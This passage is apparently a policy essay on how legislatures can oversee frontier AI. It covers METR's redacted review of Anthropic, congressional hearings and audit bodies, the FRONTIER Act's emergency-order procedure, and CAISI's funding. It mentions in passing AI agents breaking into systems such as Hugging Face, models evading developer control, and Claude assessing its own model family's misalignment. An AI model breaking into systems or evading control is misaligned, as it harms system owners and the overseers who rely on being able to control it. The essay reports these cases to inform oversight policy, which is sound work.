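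On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, according to Akinai (2026) in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun. The company could not veto METR's analysis of risk, but it could remove confidential facts. METR could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and printed a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

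One difference between the versions did become public. In August, Anthropic told readers that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence was defensible as a best guess, but it left out how close the estimate was to two, which a committee deciding whether to act would most want to know.

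A redacted report can mislead even when every remaining sentence is true, so a committee that receives one should ask for a list of the cuts, with a reason for each. It should also ask somebody who has read both versions to state in writing whether the missing material makes the risk look higher or lower. The agency can meet both requests without publishing a secret.

The committee can also ask to read the full text in confidence. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted November report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White explained that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that the cuts make METR's work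 hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied that day, in a letter with the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. A confidential copy largely meets White's concern about helping competitors, unless the company thinks the committee will leak it.

METR is an imperfect model for an inspector. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw its access at will, and that its staff are too close to the people they assess. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its criticism of Anthropic's report is some evidence that it can still be frank, though outsiders cannot know whether a more distant reviewer would have been harsher. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled method for measuring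 whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, so an auditor has no agreed standard to apply. Cotra sees this as a reason to publish the evidence and let many people argue over it. For the same reason, a committee should be wary of relying on a single reviewer, however good.

An agency's report could be easier to check than Anthropic's in some ways and harder in others. CAISI mostly tests other organisations' models, so it has no product to defend. Congress can also order CAISI to hand over records, whereas METR saw what Anthropic agreed to show it. But an agency may want to please ministers, and it may have less evidence than the developer. If a company gives CAISI a partial account, even a perfect review of CAISI's files will miss what the company left out.

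### Hearings, subpoenas and what follows

On 2 December the House Oversight Committee heard testimony on the year's break-ins by AI agents. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Democrats promised to investigate AI companies from January. Morgan Plummer of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress to require companies to test for dangerous cyber abilities before release, report serious incidents, and give independent evaluators access. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another nonprofit, wanted agencies to use existing law, because people had designed the test environments and issued the credentials. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, doubted that a rule that takes two or three years to write would still fit the technology.

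Johnson notes a problem with relying on existing law. To convict someone under the main federal hacking statute, prosecutors must show that the person intended to access a computer without authorisation, and in many of these cases no human had asked for a break-in. Members could usefully have spent the whole session on that point. But outside experts can't tell Congress what CAISI found in its unreleased evaluations. For that, members need the officials who ran the tests, and the documents beforehand. House members usually get five minutes each for questions, and a witness can use all of that time on one long answer.

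Outside witnesses are more useful when they have read the same data as the officials and speak after them, so that they can point out what the officials left unanswered. It also helps to announce questions early, so that witnesses have less reason to promise a written answer later. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) gave three weeks' notice of a session on 13 October, to which the committee had also invited the AI Security Institute. It listed sample questions, including whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing.

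If an agency refuses to hand over documents, a committee of Congress can issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce them or to testify. Most House committees let the chair issue one alone, but the minority can't issue one. Enforcement against the executive is slow. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed the former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019 and got an interview in June 2021, after the president he had served had left office. Test results delayed that long would be largely out of date. Commons committees can also send for people and papers, but Parliament has few practical ways to punish a refusal and relies heavily on embarrassment. In both legislatures, these powers are more useful as a threat to back up a negotiated request.

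British committees publish reports with numbered recommendations, and the government is expected to reply to each one within two months. Congressional committees have no general right to a reply. They can require one in the law that mandates the annual report, or raise their points through the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body. After GAO makes a recommendation, the agency has 180 days to tell Congress what it has done about it.

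A committee can follow up with little effort by reading the same section again a year later. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), on the February edition, said that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August edition, agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low but said it was plausible that those models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A committee that sets a date for its rereading could then ask the agency what it had done about the first set of criticisms.

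### Who can supply the technical skill

At Anthropic alone, six METR staff examine the company's work from inside. Few legislative committees have even one person who could do the same job, so they have to borrow experts from elsewhere.

| Body | Approximate staff | What it can do for a committee |
|---|---|---|
| Government Accountability Office | 3,500, with more than 100 in its science and technology team | Inspect an agency's records and audit its methods |
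| Congressional Research Service | 600 | Brief members quickly and in confidence |
| Office of Technology Assessment (closed 1995) | 140 at the end | Wrote long studies of new technologies for Congress |
| UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology | 20, plus visiting doctoral students | Summarise research for both Houses |
| UK Science, Innovation and Technology Committee | 11 MPs and a small secretariat | Question ministers, agencies and companies |

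GAO is best suited to check CAISI because it has a statutory right to agency records. It also gives requests from a committee's senior minority member the same priority as those from the chair, which makes it one of the few strong tools a minority has. In August 2026 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, and several colleagues asked GAO to examine staff cuts at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, reports that CISA had lost nearly a third of its workforce. Members could ask for a similar audit of CAISI's unpublished evaluations, but a full GAO audit often takes a year or more.

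The Congressional Research Service can answer a question in days, but it has no power to demand an agency's files. The Office of Technology Assessment had more technical depth than either the Research Service or GAO. Its board had equal numbers from each party and each chamber, which made its studies hard to dismiss as partisan. Critics thought them too slow and, in some cases, biased towards the Democrats. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, when it cost about $22 million a year, and GAO has since taken over some of its work. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen it with an appropriation. An office that only studied technology would still have to rely on somebody else to get the evidence.

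### AI tools for the overseers

Committees may soon be able to use software for more of the reading. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that governments have usually responded to the gap in knowledge between expert agencies and their overseers by adding procedure, which creates its own confusion. For example, a recent revision of the American standard for fine soot in the air took three years to change one number, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page preamble.

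Caputo proposes using AI tools to make complicated work easier to understand. The tools could translate technical passages, identify the assumptions behind a conclusion, and let members search a large record with their own questions. Caputo would also require any agency that uses AI to reach decisions to keep a dossier on each system's purpose, tests and versions. A change to the system large enough to amend the rule it applies would trigger new legal process. Courts would defer to an agency's use of AI only if the agency had audited the system to a set standard.

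A committee with two aides and a 186-page report can already use a model to compare two editions line by line, list every claim that lacks a number and draft questions. Caputo thinks current systems could support the basic arrangement, given testing and legal safeguards. Using AI to help an overseer verify whether an agency's conclusion is right is more ambitious, and depends on research that may not work out.

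The savings from using software to check reports would not have solved the problems of 2026. Caputo treats understanding as a precondition for accountability, but someone must also be willing to act on it. Budd and Khanna understood that CAISI had stopped publishing, but they lacked a committee majority prepared to insist on an answer. Software can't supply that majority or read pages that the agency has withheld.

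The choice of tool can also create a conflict of interest. In Anthropic's August report, Claude reviewed the misalignment assessment of its own model family. A committee that used Claude to check a report on Claude would have much the same conflict. It could run models from competing developers on the same text and have a person look up the passage behind every criticism, which takes far less time than reading the whole report unaided.

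## Review of emergency orders against AI models

A committee has months to review an annual report, but an emergency order against an AI model takes effect before any legislator has read it. Legislative control depends on how long the order can last, what members learn while it is in force, and whether someone must win a vote to continue it. No federal statute yet provides for such orders, but the administration found other ways to hold models back in 2026.

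### How the government restricted models in 2026

The Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the models went offline. Transformer traces the decision to a contest for influence around the president. The participants included former White House AI adviser David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Lutnick seems to have mattered less, although his department formally made the decision. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Transformer names eleven people involved, none of them a member of Congress.

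Export controls are usually based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department require a licence before a company sends goods, software or technology abroad, or shares certain technology with foreigners inside the United States. A control aimed at foreigners can close a model to everyone if the company can't tell which of its users are foreign. The department can act quickly because the Act frees it from the usual rules on public comment and from most court review, and doesn't require prompt notice to Congress of each new restriction. However, the chair or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction can request information that the department holds under the Act, so either could have asked for the file on Mythos and Fable.

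How far such powers extend is uncertain. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that agencies need new legislation to restrict the release of AI models, because the courts' "major questions" doctrine requires clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political weight. Requiring a licence for sales abroad is legally secure, but using that requirement to keep Americans from an American model is much easier to challenge.

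The government also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before clearing it, on even weaker legal authority. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review scheme (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). According to a lobbying firm's analysis, BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the review window is 30 days and the order imposes no new mandatory rules. Trump had been due to sign an earlier version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. When a company waits under a voluntary scheme, there is no order for a court to set aside or for legislators to vote on. Even so, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release.

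No general law required the administration to notify Congress when it made either decision. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, noted that the action against Anthropic's models showed that the federal government had no formal framework for disclosing critical AI incidents.

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bipartisan bill on 23 July that would explicitly allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The government could also restrict a model, according to *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the test is whether officials deem a system capable of "catastrophic harm", and that the sponsors cited the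 break-in at Hugging Face. Capability is a loose test, because a model can be capable of great harm for years without anybody using it that way.

### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

A rival bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, went to committee on the same day and would give the power to the Commerce Secretary. Obernolte and Trahan sponsored it, along with two more members from each party. *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, a LessWrong commentary, describes it as the core of their Great American draft without the sections on workforce, cybersecurity and research.

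The July bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. Trahan has since put forward a revised FRONTIER Act that would leave stronger state laws in force. Obernolte has not formally signed on to it, according to Hashim and colleagues.

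Another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is at an earlier stage. Its outline, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), dates from 19 November. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect after 18 months. All these bills expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Even so, the July text of section 8 shows in detail how an emergency power might work.

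**The trigger.** The Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model in one of these ways:

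- It gives help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The word "imminent" limits emergency orders less than one would expect. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the risk has to be near even if the harm is not. A model that might help somebody build a weapon next year arguably presents a risk today. Congress could narrow the definition by making the Secretary estimate how soon the harm could happen. The required size of the harm is a firmer limit. Nobody died in the Hugging Face break-in, so an order after it would have had to be based on what the agents might do next.

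Before a final order, the Secretary must issue a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods that bear on the question, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. Otherwise it needs no assessment, which gives the Secretary a reason not to publish methods, and the government had just told CAISI to stop publishing. The Secretary must also consult a new Under Secretary for AI security but may ignore the advice, and Section 8 gives CAISI no role.

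The provisional order comes first and needs only a preliminary determination, with or without a technical assessment. The Secretary must normally warn the developer and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the risk is too imminent, the Secretary can skip the warning but must explain why in writing. The order binds the developer on delivery and lasts at most 45 days. The Secretary can't issue another for the same activity unless the facts are materially different.

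The developer has ten days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and rule within 30 days of the application. The developer may see all the information behind the order, and the Secretary has to show "adequate evidence" for it. But the judge is the Secretary or an officer the Secretary picks.

**The final order.** The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force, and only after ruling on the hearing or after ten days without an application. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can then renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding about the current facts. The bill doesn't limit the number of renewals, and the sponsors' summary, Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, doesn't mention this. The Secretary must rescind an order once the developer meets its conditions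 or the risk has passed. A developer that thinks either has happened can apply for rescission and must get an answer within 14 days.

No court could review a provisional order until a final order replaced it, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, no court would ever rule on any other challenge to it. A final order could go to the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a timetable within ten days. The order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it. The judge could overturn it only if it was "arbitrary, capricious", an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, judges look at whether an official considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons, and they usually defer to the official on technical predictions. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per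 violation per day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction imposed any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. Anthropic has proposed a bill that would also, in effect, make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*.

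This clause might have stopped the export controls on Mythos and Fable, depending on the government's reasons. Officials could say they were keeping a model from foreign rivals, and the developer would then have to show that fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the motive. A quiet request, like the one that may have caused the GPT-5.6 delay, would be harder still to challenge. The clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, but a company that wants good relations with the White House has little reason to go to court. If both bills passed, the clause would also block Lieu's kill switch unless his bill expressly referred to section 8.

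### 405 days without a vote

A provisional order followed by a final order and three renewals could last 45 + 4 × 90 = 405 days. The Secretary has to report to four committees along the way: Senate Commerce, House Energy and Commerce, and the Judiciary Committee of each chamber. If every step happens at the last moment, this is what members and the public would have:

| Day | Event | What the four committees receive | What the Secretary must publish |
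|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Provisional order | Nothing yet | Nothing |
| 3 | Notice is due | The order, its preliminary basis, any technical assessment and any reasons for skipping the warning | Nothing |
| 40 | Ruling on the hearing | Notice within 7 days, but only if the ruling changes or ends the order | Nothing, unless the Secretary rescinds the order |
| 45 | Final order | By day 48, the order and the full written finding | The order and finding, with redactions |
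| 135 | First renewal | By day 138, a new finding | The renewal |
| 225 | Second renewal | By day 228, a new finding | The renewal |
| 315 | Third renewal | By day 318, a new finding | The renewal |
| 405 | Lapse, unless the Secretary renews again | By day 412, notice that the order has ended | Nothing |

The committees would also get a report at least every six months on all the orders and on the outcome of hearings and court cases. (The total falls slightly if the developer moves fast. A provisional order lapses seven days after the ruling on a hearing, so a developer that applied on day 1 would have its ruling by day 31 and the order would lapse by day 38. The whole chain would then last 398 days.)

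Three days is quick for congressional notice, and the duty to send the full finding is strong. One weakness is that, under the bill, the committees receive the Secretary's case but not the developer's reply or the hearing record, so a committee that wants both sides has to ask the company. Another is that the list of recipients omits the House Science Committee, which drafted the statute for CAISI, and the intelligence committees.

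The public might learn nothing official for 45 days. Customers would notice at once if a popular model disappeared, but not if the order concerned a model still in training or one that the developer used only for its own research. The Secretary would never have to publish a provisional order that lapsed.

The later renewals can matter even though few models stay at the frontier for a year. Unless it provides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs or weights. Developers often build new models this way, so an order against one model could delay its successors. By the third renewal, the order would look more like a standing regulation than an emergency measure.

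### Disapproval and approval

Section 8 does not give Congress a vote on emergency orders. Congress could still end an order by passing an ordinary bill, but the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill, and the president could veto it. If everyone votes, overriding a veto takes 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators, so 146 representatives or 34 senators could sustain the veto and keep the order in force.

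Legislatures can give themselves a more definite role in reviewing emergency orders in two ways. Under a disapproval rule, an order stands unless the legislature acts against it. Under an approval rule, it lapses unless a majority backs it. In Congress, if every member voted, that would take 218 representatives and either 51 senators or 50 senators and the vice president. The main difference between the rules is what happens when legislators do nothing, as they often do.

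The National Emergencies Act of 1976 is an example of how legislative disapproval of emergency action works in practice. When the president declares an emergency, dozens of special powers in other statutes become available. The Act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in each chamber but no presidential signature. It also required each chamber to meet every six months to consider such a vote, but Congress ignored this requirement for decades.

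The Supreme Court took away the majority vote in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation. A statute let either chamber of Congress cancel such a suspension on its own, and the House did so in 1975. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that the House was in effect making law. The Constitution requires both chambers to pass a law and then present it to the president, so Congress could not give one chamber that power. Justice Byron White noted in dissent that nearly 200 statutes contained some kind of legislative veto. In 1985 Congress amended the emergencies law to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

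Presidents have declared more than 80 emergencies under the National Emergencies Act, and Congress has ended only one by resolution, the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023. The Biden administration had already planned to end that emergency a month later. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the southern border, the Senate by 59 to 41. Those votes would have ended it under the Act's original 1976 rules, but by 2019 the president could veto such a resolution. Trump did, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding the veto.

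The National Emergencies Act provides a fast track that gives a committee 15 calendar days to report a resolution ending an emergency. In March 2025, when members wanted to challenge the emergencies behind new tariffs, the House majority adopted a rule that no remaining day of that year's session counted as a calendar day. A new AI law with a guaranteed vote would have the same weakness, because each chamber controls its own procedure.

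An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but renewal takes only a notice. The Congressional Record (2026) for 1 September includes, in a list of letters to the House, a notice extending the 2018 emergency over foreign interference in elections for another year. The Congressional Record (2026) for 12 May has a similar notice for the emergency over technology supply chains, which Trump declared in a 2019 order. Section 8 is better in one respect, because each renewal requires a new written finding. But a Secretary who has made the finding once can usually find reasons to make it again, and Congress has no fast-track procedure.

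Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations without asking Parliament first, but they must lay them before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable. The regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Parliament can also cancel or amend them, but only if both Houses pass a resolution to do so. Even approved regulations expire after 30 days, so ministers who want to keep the rules in force must make new regulations and win new votes. If Parliament is away and not due back within five days, the Act requires its recall. A chain of orders lasting 405 days would need about 14 sets of regulations.

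No government has ever used this power. During the Covid-19 pandemic, ministers relied mainly on a 1984 public health law, whose urgent procedure allowed them 28 days, not counting long adjournments, before a vote was required. They imposed England's first lockdown on 26 March 2020, and the Commons approved it on 4 May. A strict approval rule may therefore do little if officials can choose a law with a looser one, so the clause making section 8 the only route would be even more valuable if Congress added a vote.

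*Chadha* doesn't rule out requiring congressional approval. Congress can grant a power for a fixed period and extend it only by passing a joint resolution, which goes to the president like a bill. Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, proposed this for national emergencies in 2019, with a limit of 30 days. A president whose own Secretary wants the extension has good reason to sign it. The law would also need to limit Senate debate, or 41 senators could block a vote on the extension and let the order expire.

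For AI models, the vote could sensibly come on day 135, when the first final order expires. By then the committees would have had the full finding for 87 days, and the developer would have had its hearing and at least a chance to reach a court. A risk that still exists after four and a half months is more a matter for ordinary legislation than an emergency. For the first 135 days, disapproval would be enough, preferably with a fast track, because wrongly releasing a dangerous model in that period would probably do more harm than wrongly holding a model back.

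### Whether a vote would be too slow, leak secrets or politicise safety

Speed is a good reason to let the Secretary act first. Mark and Scher warn that even ordinary agency procedure may be too slow for AI, and no legislature could debate a model's release in the hours after a dangerous discovery. But a vote on day 135 does not delay the order, which is already in force. Congress can also act quickly, as it did when it authorised military force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

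The more serious worry is that Congress will not vote at all. In October 2023 the House went 22 days without a Speaker and could not pass legislation. Under an approval rule, a deadlock like that could put a dangerous model back on sale even if most members wanted it kept off the market. Congress could allow one short extension if either chamber is unable to meet, and borrow the British rule on recall. This would not help if leaders refused to schedule a vote, but they would have to answer for the model's return. Under a disapproval rule, the same refusal leaves the order in force and attracts little attention.

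Concerns about leaks are easier to address for a final order than for a provisional one, because the Secretary would already have published the redacted order by the time of the vote. Debating that public text would reveal nothing new. Some members would also want the redacted evidence, which either chamber could discuss in a secret session like the one the House held on surveillance in March 2008. Leaks would still be dangerous in biology and chemistry, where users of similar models could learn what to try from a careless remark about what a model did. This is a reason to confine the technical details to a classified annex, although most members would then be voting partly on trust.

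Safety decisions may already be political, which weakens the complaint that votes would politicise them. In Transformer's account of the Anthropic case, access to the president had a great deal of effect and CAISI's tests had little. A recorded vote would at least show who supported an order, but it wouldn't make members judge the evidence well. In the 2019 vote on the border emergency, 41 of the 53 Republican senators sided with a president of their own party. Members might likewise approve a poorly justified order against a company that the president dislikes, or let a justified one lapse because the developer employs many people in their state or district. Congress could make both harder by requiring a technical assessment for every final order, whether or not the Secretary has published any methods, and by sending the assessment and the developer's reply to all members several weeks before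 they vote.

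## Budgets, appointments and expiry dates

The FRONTIER Act would give Congress no vote on an emergency order, but Congress votes every year on money for the department that would issue one. An agency without money can't test anything, so this vote is potentially a stronger control than any report. It is also a clumsy one, because cutting an agency's budget is much easier than using the budget to make the agency do one particular thing.

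### How money reaches an agency

In the US Congress, an authorisation is a law that permits spending, usually up to a stated sum, and an appropriation is a separate law that provides the money. Different committees write the two. An authorisation provides no money without an appropriation, but an agency can operate for years on appropriations alone. CAISI has done so since 2023, under NIST's general powers.

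NIST sends its budget request to the Commerce Department, which fits it to the Secretary's priorities and passes it to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Congress sees only what the president sends, so a committee can't tell whether CAISI's managers asked for more. Congress requires the Consumer Product Safety Commission to send legislators its original request when it sends it to OMB, and a one-sentence provision could create a similar rule for CAISI.

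Appropriations acts mostly give large sums to large accounts. The act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed on 23 January, provided $1,249.2 million for NIST's main research account, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). The instruction about CAISI is in an explanatory statement that accompanied the act. The statement, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, provides "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million is for CAISI. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could give CAISI $3 million and still comply.

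Courts don't usually enforce instructions that appear only in committee reports. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court let the Indian Health Service end a programme that committee reports had described but no statute required. Agencies mostly obey anyway, because the same committees decide next year's money. In its report *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), the House Appropriations Committee warns that if agencies stop respecting its wishes, it may write the details into law and take away their freedom to move money at all.

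That report also calls for 30 days' notice by letter before an agency shifts funds beyond certain limits. For an increase, the limit is $500,000 or 5 per cent of the programme, whichever is less; the two are equal for a $10 million centre. The agency must also give notice before relocating employees or reorganising or renaming an office. Commerce spending laws have contained similar clauses for years, and NIST based the organisation chart in its 2027 budget request on a reorganisation it had reported to the appropriators. Committee staff could therefore ask whether the department gave notice of CAISI's new name in October, or of the reported transfer of three officials to the White House.

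The committees also check how the agency spends its money. For fiscal 2026 they required a spending plan by 9 March, 45 days after enactment. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes a duty to immediately report cost overruns above 10 per cent, and reviews of grants and contracts by the Commerce Department's inspector general. The committees can catch waste and fraud this way, but they will seldom find out if CAISI spent its money honestly on tests that were too easy.

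### CAISI's budget and the rival figures

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. NIST's own budget officials give a slightly higher current figure, $11.0 million, in Gates and Szakal (2026), *NIST Budget Update*, without explaining the difference. The proposals for later years are much further apart:

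| Proposal | Yearly amount for CAISI | Type of decision |
|---|---|---|
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $28 million | Request |
| House committee's bill for fiscal 2027 | Up to $15 million | Appropriation |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million, 2027 to 2032 | Authorisation |
| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million, 2027 to 2029 | Authorisation |
| FRONTIER Act | None | No authorisation for CAISI or for the new Under Secretary |

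The administration asked for this increase while proposing to cut NIST's total budget from $1,847.1 million to $854.0 million. Much of the 2026 total was for local projects that members of Congress had added, and without those the cut is about 28 per cent. The administration also requested more for CAISI than H.R. 9363 would authorise, so a law meant to strengthen the centre could authorise less than the president wanted to spend on it. Under House rules a member can object to an appropriation above the authorised level, although the House often waives the rule.

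Representative Obernolte, who sponsored H.R. 9363, called its $20 million "insufficient" when the House Science Committee approved the bill in June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, conceding that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chair, supported a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, would have voted for the amendment. In July, Michael Kratsios told the committee that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", mainly because companies pay testers much more than the government does.

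Nobody on record in these exchanges thought $20 million was enough or produced a costing for $100 million. If each technical employee costs $350,000 a year, including overheads and equipment, $10 million pays for roughly 29 people, $20 million for 57 and $100 million for 286, excluding any large computing costs. In April, a coalition letter from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations asked the appropriators for more money but named no sum (ARI, 2026).

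The best argument for a budget near $100 million is Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute has put its budget at about £66 million a year, or nearly $90 million, in an economy roughly an eighth the size of America's. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap in spending, because the NSA and other American agencies also test models and pay for it from their own budgets, some of which are secret. Ministers decide how much the institute gets. MPs vote on a total for the whole department, cannot increase it, and last voted down a spending request in 1919, so the larger British sum does not reflect tighter control by Parliament.

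The House committee's $15 million would also have to cover a NIST grant programme for secure AI chips and for technology that verifies a chip's location. The committee set no limit on the grants, so they could absorb the entire increase. It attached no condition about publishing evaluations, but it wrote its report in May, before officials told CAISI to stop publishing them. The final statement for fiscal 2027 could still require a quarterly list of the evaluations CAISI has completed but not released.

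Congress had not settled that year's budget by 8 December 2026. The House committee had approved its Commerce bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The Senate committee did not publish its draft until 12 November (McKenzie, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, 2026). A stopgap law kept the government open until 11 December.

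On 8 December, House appropriators of both parties introduced another continuing resolution. The House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would move the expiry date to 19 March 2027. It provides full-year money for only two of the twelve spending bills, those for Congress and for military construction and veterans, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026). Smith (2026) reports in *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027* that the Senate was preparing a much broader bill, and the chambers had three days to agree.

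Stopgaps generally continue the previous year's rate and forbid new activities. If the House version becomes law, CAISI will have about $4.7 million for the first 170 days of the fiscal year, based on a rate of $10 million a year. At the rate the president requested, it would have had $13 million over the same period. The chip grants could not start, and a House with a new Democratic majority would decide funding for the rest of the year.

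### When the executive holds money back

The executive can also defeat an appropriation by not spending it, a practice called impoundment. Richard Nixon did this on a large scale in the early 1970s, and Congress responded with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. Under the Act, a president who wants to cancel funds must send Congress a proposal and may withhold the funds for 45 days while Congress is in session. The president must then release the funds unless Congress has passed a law approving the cancellation. The president may also delay spending within a fiscal year for limited reasons, such as saving money through efficiency, but not because of a policy disagreement.

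GAO monitors compliance and can sue to make the government release withheld funds. It sued only once in the Act's first fifty years, in 1975, and the government released the funds before a court ruled. GAO's findings carry no penalty. In 2020, GAO concluded that OMB had broken the law by withholding military aid to Ukraine, months after OMB had released most of the aid.

In July 2025 Congress agreed to cancel about $9 billion, mostly foreign aid, at President Trump's request. In late August Trump proposed cancelling another $4.9 billion of foreign aid. The Impoundment Control Act lets a president withhold money for 45 days while Congress considers such a request, but the fiscal year ended sooner, so the money would expire whether or not Congress agreed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) regards such "pocket rescissions" as illegal. In September the Supreme Court let the administration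 keep withholding most of the money while a lawsuit by aid groups continued. It also indicated that the Act probably bars private groups from suing as these groups had, which would leave enforcement largely to GAO.

The dispute has since spread to research funding. In November 2026 the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described growing concern in Congress about agencies that delay or redirect research money or fail to spend it. The foundation campaigns for science funding, but it cites provisions in the Senate's own drafts that would tighten reporting on spending plans.

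CAISI is less exposed to a pocket rescission than foreign aid was, because Congress has traditionally let NIST keep its research money until it is spent. But the Impoundment Control Act gives CAISI little protection. Its allocation is under 1 per cent of NIST's research account, and the instruction sets only a maximum, so NIST could leave CAISI's posts empty and spend the money on other research without impounding anything. To protect the centre, Congress would have to write "not less than" a stated sum for CAISI into the text of the appropriations act. The House committee wants quarterly reports on uncommitted money, which would then show whether NIST was spending that sum, provided they listed CAISI separately.

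### Fees from the companies

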